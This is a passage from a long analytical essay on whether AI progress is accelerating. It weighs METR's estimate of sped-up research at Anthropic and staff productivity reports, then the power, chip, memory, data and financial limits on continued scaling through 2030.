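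Cotra's own estimate is roughly 10, though she says the true number could be substantially higher or lower. She compares it to every researcher at Anthropic thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast. Ten times as many employees would accomplish much less, because large teams are less efficient than a single very fast person.

The result depends heavily on METR's estimates, which are uncertain. The next table repeats the calculation for the low, middle and high values of METR's range. It uses exponents of 0.5, assumes that software previously supplied half of all progress, and leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

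| Labour uplift needed if | Pace rose 1.3× | Pace rose 2× | Pace rose 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI caused all of the increase | 2.6× | 9× | 25× |
| AI caused 80 percent of it | 2.2× | 6.8× | 18× |
| AI caused half of it | 1.7× | 4× | 9× |

METR's evidence is compatible with an uplift factor of about 2, which would be impressive but not astonishing, and also with one above 10.

### What the companies report about their own research

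Cotra supports her estimate with informal reports from Anthropic's staff. In Slack polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had raised similar concerns in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions weren't detailed enough, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In METR's first trial, programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

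People also mean different things by "productive". When Anthropic appeared to claim a fourfold gain from an earlier Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, with a true fourfold labour uplift, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to trade them for technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay called an uplift that large very unlikely. An engineer who writes code four times as fast but spends most of the day on other things has a much smaller uplift.

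Measuring output avoids relying on people's impressions but has its own problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. METR's note *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* puts the likely gain much closer to twofold than eightfold. Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. If coding is only part of the research process, a lot of the research time would remain even if Claude wrote all the code.

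A measure that Anthropic published in September comes closer to measuring autonomy. The company used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision, and the share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated this trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The share can't grow for long at the rate it did from February to August, so the forecast depends on how hard the remaining work is to automate. If Claude took over the easiest projects first, the last quarter of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

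OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October, its agents succeeded 35 percent of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, which is a reason for caution about the more dramatic reports from Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers could still become much more productive by giving agents the right tasks and correcting the results, but it is hard to see how agents that fail so often could make every part of research ten times as fast. Anthropic's newest internal models may be better.

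### Other explanations for the doubling

METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiment compute is a separate input. If Anthropic also gave its researchers far more compute for experiments than the old trend implied, a smaller speedup from AI could explain the same progress. Here is the effect on a company whose software progress has tripled, using the earlier exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the two inputs are multiplied together.

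| Experiment compute, compared with its old trend | Same | 2× | 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift needed | 7.4× | 4.2× | 2.4× |
| Share of the speed-up due to labour | 100% | 72% | 43% |

If experiment compute were at four times the old trend, it would account for more than half of the speed-up, and the required labour uplift would fall by two thirds.

AI agents run on chips, and a company can get more work out of the same model by running more copies of it for longer. Some of the apparent gain from smarter models may therefore come from spending more on running them. This makes little difference to users of the formula today, because the formula counts labour regardless of its cost. But an uplift that depends on running ever more agents can keep growing only while the company can find chips for them.

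METR notes that it may also have overestimated the acceleration because Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025. If the company's normal pace was 25 percent faster than its pace before then, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.5. A company that is behind in some area can also improve quickly for a while by adopting methods that others already use.

Data from other companies could help to separate these explanations. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its public index to April 2024, a year and a half before Anthropic's, and the index has climbed fairly steadily since late 2024. This is consistent with Anthropic's recent surge being partly specific to Anthropic. The evidence is weak, though, because the public index doesn't include the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate, and other companies may have similar unreleased models.

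Even a real doubling might apply only to some kinds of work. AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and METR is less sure how the acceleration carries over to broader, vaguer tasks. This limits any conclusion about autonomy, because a model can improve quickly at problems with a clear answer and still be poor at choosing which problems to work on, as the agents were in the Princeton-based team's research trial.

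METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates appeared to have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

Many informed people had expected less. METR's team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's surprise is a reason to take the finding seriously, since it doesn't seem to have set out to confirm an existing belief. METR also doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work, although they have given it access to models and free use of them.

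But one organisation's judgement of evidence that nobody else can see is still a weak basis for a forecast. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should ask for the full report and, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed, subpoena Anthropic. METR could take the less drastic step of repeating the study at OpenAI or Google. If it found a similar doubling there, a slow start or a few unusual models would be a much less likely explanation.

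### Whether the pace will keep rising

Cotra's article is subtitled "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. On this reasoning, a tenfold uplift produces better models, which raise the uplift again, so each round takes less time than the last. Mowshowitz also writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or companies could choose to stop.

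The extrapolation is naive because METR's main measurement shows one change of pace, and a compounding acceleration would need many. Cotra's own adjustment for harder ideas also weakens it. In the example where the pace of software progress tripled, the labour uplift had to grow 16-fold in a year just to keep that pace. If the staff polls are right that productivity doubled in about four months, that is a rate of eightfold a year. This is less than the example requires, so progress would slow down. If ideas get harder more gradually than the example assumes, eightfold growth could be enough for the pace to keep rising.

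More data would help, but not immediately. The table compares three possible futures, assuming Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as it used to. One unit of progress is the amount Anthropic used to make in a year.

| What happens to the pace | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| It halves every year | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| It stays the same | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
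| It doubles every year | 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.3 |

After six months, the three futures differ by less than half a year of progress at the old rate, a gap that one unusually good or bad model could hide. METR's estimate for the past year still had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, even though METR had access to models the public had never seen. So by spring 2027, a compounding acceleration might look much like one that had already ended. The futures should be easier to tell apart after a year, provided the benchmarks behind AECI haven't saturated.

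Another approach is to look for the effects of faster research. In an August 2026 study for METR, Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up the rate of discovery. Outsiders can repeat this kind of test without anyone's permission. But companies have good reasons to keep their best algorithms secret, so a speed-up in AI research could be well under way before it appears in any public count.

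## Checking the physical limits: power, chips and data

Much of AI's progress so far has come from using more computation to train models. A larger model can learn more patterns but needs more data, and the computation required rises with both model size and the amount of data. Models improve fairly predictably as computation increases, but each equal improvement takes several times as much computation as the last. Training GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, which in 2019 could produce only rudimentary text.

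A steady climb in capability has therefore depended on multiplying training compute every year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. A separate Epoch AI study found that the computing performance of the leading clusters, large groups of chips that work together, grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025, while their power needs doubled every year. Performance rose faster than power because chips became more efficient. Companies also trained each model for longer and switched to less precise numbers, which chips can process faster.

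In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year until 2030. At that rate, a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation), 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training run. The table shows Epoch's estimates of the largest run that each physical limit would allow by 2030.

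| Limit | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across many sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Communication delays | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's was probably feasible, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, also argues that the trends can continue to 2030, but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

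The largest known training run so far, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4's. If compute grows 5 times a year, another 400-fold increase would take 3.7 years, until spring 2029. At 4 times a year, it would take 4.3 years. Companies disclose little about their newest models, so outsiders can't tell whether compute is still growing that fast.

### Electric power

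Epoch estimated the power needed for the 2030 run by scaling up Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training used 16,000 chips and 27 megawatts. The new run would take 5,000 times as much calculation. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise numbers to double that gain, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

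27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts

Epoch rounded this to 6 gigawatts. More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, expect the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 10 gigawatts.

In September 2026, the largest AI data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which drew about 0.95 gigawatts, roughly as much as a very large aluminium smelter. The next table shows how much power the largest data centre would draw if this figure doubled every year or every ten months. The record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

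| Gigawatts in September | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 12 months | 0.95 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Doubling every 10 months | 0.95 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 11.5 | 26 |

Announced sites fall somewhat short of this. Ostrovsky describes a Meta data centre whose first phase should open by early 2028 with 1.7 gigawatts, but yearly doubling would require about 2.4 gigawatts by then. Epoch AI expects no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects two much larger sites to then open and bring capacity back to the trend.

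Fifteen gigawatts is a modest amount for the United States as a whole, about 3 percent of the average power the country is expected to generate in 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026) gives the government's forecast for the year as almost 4,390 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of about 500 gigawatts. Delivering 15 gigawatts to one place is much harder than generating it, because the country's largest power plant has a capacity of only about 7 gigawatts. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, forecast 30 gigawatts of growth from data centres between 2024 and 2030. One 15-gigawatt site would take half of that. A company that wanted 15 gigawatts for one model would probably have to connect several sites.

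The supply of US data-centre capacity looks larger than it did in 2024, when Epoch's central estimate for 2030 was 90 gigawatts, about 30 of them for AI. Companies have since announced another 300 gigawatts for 2027 to 2030, and Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that they will build 121. The forecast discounts later plans much more heavily, and only 49 of the 191 gigawatts announced for 2029 and 2030 are expected on time. In the forecast, slow construction alone delays nearly a third of the capacity expected in 2027 and 2028 beyond its planned year, far more than political pauses do.

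Forecasts of AI's total power use are much further apart. Ostrovsky projects that US AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects all the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is an average of 114 gigawatts, including ordinary cloud computing and every other country. Part of the difference is that data centres rarely run at full capacity. The rest is a real disagreement, since Ostrovsky's figure extends the trend and the IEA's allows for equipment shortages. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that AI-focused data centres will triple their power use by 2030, or about 25 percent growth a year. If that is right, the largest sites can keep doubling every year only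 by taking a growing share of the total.

Comparing growth rates is a common way to present the power problem, but it makes the problem look worse than it is because the grid is far larger than data centres' demand. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, cites an insurance broker's figures, in which demand from data centres grows 19 percent a year and the grid 2 percent. US data centres used about 20 gigawatts on average in 2024, so 19 percent growth would add about 4 gigawatts in a year. The country generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so 2 percent growth would add nearly 10. At these rates, it would take about six years for data centres' yearly growth to exceed the grid's, although homes and factories also need some of the new power. US generation barely grew for decades partly because demand didn't either, so its past growth isn't a ceiling.

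The more immediate problem is the time it takes to connect a site. Building a transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA's 2025 report, and IEA analysts estimated that about 20 percent of planned data centres risked delays. Equipment has become scarcer since Epoch's study, which assumed that companies could build a gas plant in under two years. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that by 2026, customers waited five years for gas turbines and two to three for transformers.

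Some developers are building their own power plants to avoid the wait for a grid connection. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of these plants but have started building only 5.6. The IEA estimates that on-site gas plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. PJM has also proposed a 12-month process for studying new data centres and power plants together, but it doesn't expect to accept the first applications until late 2027.

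Making data centres' power use more flexible could help more quickly. Grids are built to meet demand in a few peak hours a year, so they have power to spare the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. But training runs need steady power, and companies don't want expensive chips to sit idle.

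### Chips and packaging

Epoch measured the supply of chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million of them. If a single company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold 20.2 million. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power they sell each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will pass 100 million in autumn 2027. Even at 50 percent a year, it would pass that mark by the end of 2029, so this part of the 2024 study has held up well.

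The assumption about one company's share is less secure. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025. A company with 8 percent of the supply would have 20 million H100 equivalents only once the world had 250 million. The world would reach that total in autumn 2028 if supply grew 2.5 times a year, but not until 2032 if it grew 50 percent a year.

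The supply of chips can't grow this fast forever. Wiblin, the host of the July podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20 percent a year. AI chips could multiply much faster because they began with a small share of factory capacity. In 2024, Nvidia's H100s needed about 5 percent of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. That left AI chips room to grow about 20-fold by displacing other products, but no further unless the factories expanded. Epoch expected advanced chip production to expand by 5 to 20 percent a year.

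Better chip designs also add computing power. Shipments of Google's AI chips from Broadcom rose about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled because newer chips are more powerful.

For now, factories have more trouble with packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC planned to more than double its main packaging line during 2024, to about 34,000 wafers a month, and then expand by 60 percent a year until 2026. The IEA still lists advanced packaging among the shortages it expects to persist for years. New packaging plants would ease the shortage, but they need specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers.

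A shortage of chips also affects autonomy directly, because an agent that works for hours needs chips the whole time. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an H100 rose 50 percent between December 2025 and July 2026, even though much better chips were available and the world's total compute was tripling each year. He thinks demand is probably growing faster than supply. Companies have partly made up for the shortage by using chips more efficiently. According to Epoch, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

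### Memory

An AI chip can calculate only as fast as its memory delivers numbers, so it needs high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor. In 2024, manufacturers had already sold nearly all of this memory they could make until 2026. They were raising output two- to threefold that year, mostly by converting production lines for ordinary memory, but they can't keep converting lines indefinitely.

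SK Hynix, the leading producer, forecast that demand for memory would grow 60 percent a year, and an analyst firm forecast that output would grow 45 percent a year. If supply grew at those rates, it would multiply by about 10 or 6 over the five years to 2030. Computing power growing 2.5 times a year would multiply by nearly 100. Unless memory production grows faster than forecast, each unit of computing power would have about a tenth as much memory or less.

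Companies can manage with less memory by storing numbers less precisely or designing models that move less data. Manufacturers could also build more memory factories, but they have been cautious in case demand falls. Customers in 2026 were waiting one to two years for high-end memory. Epoch's 2024 study treated memory and packaging as one problem because Epoch expected both to grow at similar rates. Two years later, memory looks like the weaker part of that estimate.

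### Training data

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2024 the largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch estimated that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as many. The best use of compute increases the size of a model in proportion to its data. Thirty times the data therefore goes with a model 30 times as large, which takes 900 times as much calculation:

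30 × 30 = 900

That would allow a training run about 4,000 times the size of GPT-4's, less than half of what the trend requires by 2030. Epoch expected images and video to help, but its estimate for data has a wide range, mainly because it didn't know how much they would add. An image might provide 22 tokens or 100, and developers might discard most of the material as low quality or reuse what they keep ten times.

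Models can also produce data for training other models, especially where a program can check the answers. Epoch estimated that using such data would roughly double the computation needed to train a model, but left this data out of its ranges because the evidence was mixed. Since then, reinforcement learning has made a shortage of web text less important in programming and mathematics. It helps less with work that only an experienced person can judge.

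*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, is more pessimistic. It argues that natural text will run out around 2029 and that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model has already learned from text. If so, more practice on checkable tasks would soon stop improving models. The rapid gains of 2026 are some evidence against this, but they could also be the last easy gains.

### Communication between chips

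Adding more chips doesn't necessarily make a training run finish sooner. A model processes its data in batches and has to finish each one before starting the next. Every batch passes through all the model's layers and back, which takes at least 110 microseconds per layer on the hardware Epoch examined.

A hypothetical model with 1,000 layers would therefore need at least 0.11 seconds per batch, so it could process about 210 million batches in nine months. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is nearly 13 quadrillion tokens. This is more than 800 times the largest training sets of 2024, so developers would run out of data long before they ran out of time.

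Larger models are affected more, because they have more layers and their chips have to exchange more data. Epoch put the absolute limit at 150,000 to 5 million times GPT-4's training compute, but runs can become inefficient well before that. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch paper, chips would spend more time moving data than calculating in runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. Training runs could reach that size in late 2027 if Grok 4 is a fair starting point and compute grows fivefold each year. Larger batches, more direct connections between chips and bigger groups of chips in each server would raise the threshold.

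Splitting a training run between distant data centres would add little delay. Epoch calculated that the time light takes to travel an 11,000-kilometre fibre-optic loop around the main US data centres would add about 0.11 seconds per batch. Training across several sites is still uncommon, and so far companies have demonstrated it only for models below the frontier. Power limits may force them to do it by 2030, so their lack of experience is a bigger concern than the delay.

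### Doing more with the same compute

Power can't keep doubling for long after 2030. Five more doublings would take the imaginary 15-gigawatt site to 486 gigawatts by 2035, about what the United States generates today. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that repeating this decade's growth in compute would take until about 2050, partly because budgets can't keep growing as fast.

Better algorithms can make up for some of the missing compute, because effective compute depends on both algorithms and physical compute. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. A commonly used figure is threefold a year, which means that matching a year-old model takes a third as much training compute. Another estimate is sixfold, and the highest range from 16-fold to 60-fold.

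The estimates differ partly because people measure different things. A small new model can match last year's best and seem enormously efficient, but its developer may have trained it on the larger model's answers, which reduces the cost of catching up more than the cost of going further. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of task. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, though cheaper chips and lower prices account for some of that.

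The true figure determines how much a shortage of chips or power would slow progress. Suppose METR's time horizon now doubles every four months, training compute grows fivefold a year, and each doubling requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor. The table shows how the doubling time would change if compute growth fell to 2.5-fold a year or stopped.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | 3× | 6× | 16× | 60× |
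|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time if compute grows 2.5× a year | 5.4 months | 5.0 months | 4.8 months | 4.6 months |
| Doubling time if compute stops growing | 9.9 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 months | 5.6 months |

Halving the yearly growth factor has little effect in any column. Even with no new compute, horizons would double in under ten months.

The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, as the earlier formula for research output showed. Some improvements also help only in large models, so a company that stopped building larger ones would benefit less from those improvements. And if the cheapest new models get much of their ability from larger ones, their progress would slow when the larger models stopped improving. These effects would probably be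 delayed, so a chip shortage in 2028 might not fully affect capabilities until later.

### Work in the physical world

None of the calculations so far apply to jobs that involve moving, building or growing things. Suppose a biologist has to run ten experiments one after another, each with two weeks of planning and analysis and eight weeks of waiting for cells to grow. An AI system that did all the planning and analysis instantly would cut the project from 100 weeks to 80, making it only 1.25 times as fast.

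The system could save more time by choosing better experiments. If it needed five instead of ten, the project would take 40 weeks. It could also run several at once or replace some with simulations. Equipment can improve quickly too. Human genome sequencing grew 3.3 times a year between 2008 and 2015, according to Epoch's 2024 study. Physical work can therefore get faster, but each kind has to be redesigned separately, and some waiting will remain.

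Robots would let AI systems do physical work without people, but the robots must first be manufactured. A stock of one million robots would take ten years to reach a billion if it doubled every year, as mobile phones did in the early 1980s, and 17 years if it grew by 50 percent a year, as solar power did in the 2000s. Epoch's analysis of robot production therefore covers how long factories take to build and whether suppliers can make enough parts, as well as how capable the robots are.

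The slowest step in building a data centre can delay the whole project. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. xAI brought a smaller one of 140 megawatts online in 122 days. But a transmission line to supply a data centre can take four to eight years. An AI system that designed the line in an afternoon would save some of that time, but the builders would still have to wait for permits and transformers.

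## Checking the economic limits: cost, revenue and remaining human tasks

Much of the money for AI's chips, buildings and power lines comes from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Their capital spending, which goes on data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment, came to more than $400 billion in 2025. In January 2026 they planned to spend about $640 billion that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans at about $725 billion by spring and between $720 billion and $740 billion in October.

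Only Microsoft had lowered its plan since July, by $5 billion, because suppliers were delivering capacity late. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Microsoft's finance chief saying that demand still "exceeds supply".

### How long spending can keep growing

If the four companies spend $730 billion this year, their combined spending will have grown by about 80 percent. The table shows how their spending would compare with world output if it kept growing at that rate and world output grew 5 percent a year, including inflation. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

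| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, trillions of dollars | 0.73 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 25 | 80 | 261 |
| World output, trillions of dollars | 124 | 137 | 151 | 166 | 183 | 202 |
| Spending as a share of output | 0.6% | 1.7% | 5% | 15% | 44% | 129% |

Growth would have to slow long before 2036. Roughly a quarter of the world's output goes into investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories, and if growth continued at this rate, these four companies would need all of that investment by 2033.

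They may run short of their own money much sooner. In the first nine months of 2026 they invested $496.7 billion, while their businesses brought in $498 billion in cash, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Since then, their investment has grown 93 percent and the cash from their businesses only 24 percent. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

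Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America estimates spending of as much as $1.16 trillion by the largest data-centre companies, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. A trillion dollars would be a 37 percent increase, less than half of this year's growth rate. If growth then stayed at 37 percent, the four companies' spending wouldn't reach a quarter of the world's output until 2040.

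Investors have already shown some impatience. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the day after its October results, although slower growth in its search business was part of the reason.

### What customers pay

Lenders will keep providing money only if they expect customers to pay eventually. The best figures on that come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in November. The figures for 2023 to 2025 should be audited, because US rules require audited annual statements in such a filing. Companies usually don't have interim figures audited, so those for 2026 probably aren't. The table combines numbers from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

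| Anthropic, billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.04 | 0.39 | 4.6 | 33.2 |
| Operating loss | 0.55 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 1.3 |

The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months of 2026. Most of that is an accounting charge on notes Anthropic had issued that convert into shares. As its valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders.

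OpenAI hasn't published accounts. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report of a $10.9 billion operating loss. The two companies also count revenue differently, so comparisons are rough.

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it's the hardest to game. In the spring he calculated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. He wondered whether Anthropic could sustain its tenfold yearly growth or would fall back to OpenAI's three- to fourfold. In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent and OpenAI's by nearly 50 percent, both equivalent to about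 fivefold growth a year.

Since then they have diverged again. Anthropic's annualized revenue, its current sales pace extended over a full year, rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections.

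Anthropic's revenue cannot keep growing tenfold or fivefold a year. At tenfold, it would pass the world's economic output in early 2030, and at fivefold, in 2031.

### Whether revenue can cover the spending

In the third quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion, while the four big spenders invested about $210 billion. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the equipment lasts for years and also serves other customers. Alphabet put about 65 percent of its technical investment into servers and networks, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centres, which last 7 to 40. If all four companies split their $730 billion that way, and the data centres lasted 20 years, this year's purchases would cost about $92 billion a year:

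$475 billion / 6 + $255 billion / 20 ≈ $92 billion

The two AI companies' annualized revenue was about $131 billion this autumn. That is more than the $92 billion, but the $92 billion leaves out electricity, staff, interest and everything bought in earlier years, and each further year of growth adds a larger bill. With help from other customers, current revenue could support spending at roughly today's level. To support spending that keeps growing by 80 percent a year, revenue would have to grow about as fast.

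Anthropic has made a similar bet. Most of its computing goes into research, training and its own use of Claude. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. For each dollar it spent on computing, Anthropic earned $0.40 in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Its nine-month costs imply that this fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter.

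Anthropic has also committed to nearly $900 billion of future spending, almost all of it on computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, which is more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in October. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, published by Understanding AI, concludes that revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the third-quarter slowdown means programmers already have about as much of Claude Code as they want, Anthropic could struggle to pay.

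Some of its suppliers are also its investors, and the filing warns that these suppliers depend on outside financing. If a few lenders became cautious, the growth of computing power could therefore slow even while the models kept improving.

### What an agent costs per job

Employers will hand work to an agent mainly where it costs them less than a person. Ord worries that the cost of running the best agents could be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do, which METR's time horizons could hide. Each new agent would then be more capable but worse value compared with a person.

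So far, AI agents don't seem to have become more expensive relative to people on METR's tasks. Redwood Research divided the cost of an agent's average successful run by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. That ratio, measured at each frontier model's 50% time horizon, hadn't risen from one model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon doubled about every three months.

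The ratio covers only successful runs, but users also pay for failures. Suppose a person would charge $600 for a four-hour job and an agent costs 1/32 of that, about $19 per attempt. If half of its attempts succeed, and each attempt is independent of the last, a success costs $38 on average. Someone also has to check the work, and at $150 an hour, 20 minutes of checking adds $50 per attempt, or $100 per success. The total of $138 is still less than a quarter of what the person would charge, but nearly three quarters of it pays for human checking. Making the agent reliable enough to leave unchecked would therefore save much more than making it cheaper, which would hardly help.

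### Why prices fall while bills rise

The cost of a given level of performance has been falling very fast, as the figures on training and running models showed. But Gundlach and colleagues, quoted in METR (2026), found that "achieving frontier performance continues to demand higher frontier expenditure".

These trends are compatible because people give the best model different jobs over time. The numbers in this example are invented, and a person's time again costs $150 an hour.

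| | Tokens used | Price per million tokens | Cost | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model this year, one-hour job | 1 million | $10 | $10 | 6.7% |
| Cheap model next year, same job | 1 million | $1 | $1 | 0.7% |
| Best model next year, eight-hour job | 8 million | $10 | $80 | 6.7% |

The price of the one-hour job falls by 90 percent, while the cost of a run at the frontier rises eightfold. The best model still costs the same percentage of what a person would cost. If the eight-hour job had needed 24 million tokens, that percentage would have risen to 20, which is the case that worries Ord.

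Companies seem to be experiencing both trends. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. But in a recent Capgemini study, 59 percent of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as AI costs exceeded budgets.

Scarce chips could also make agents more expensive. Todd estimated in the spring that an H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten workers with the abilities of GPT-5, or 20 cents an hour per worker. He thinks that if AI became as good as a human remote worker while chips were still scarce, buyers might bid the price per worker up towards a typical white-collar wage of about $50 an hour, or $500 an hour for a chip running ten workers. Agents would then save employers very little, although such high prices would also pay for many new chip factories.

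### METR's expenditure horizon

Cost per task is a good measure when a task is either done or not done. But much research is open-ended, so it has to be measured by how much improvement a given budget buys. METR (2026) proposed a measure for this in July called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent achieves as much as a person with the same budget. The agent is better value below that amount, and the person is better value above it.

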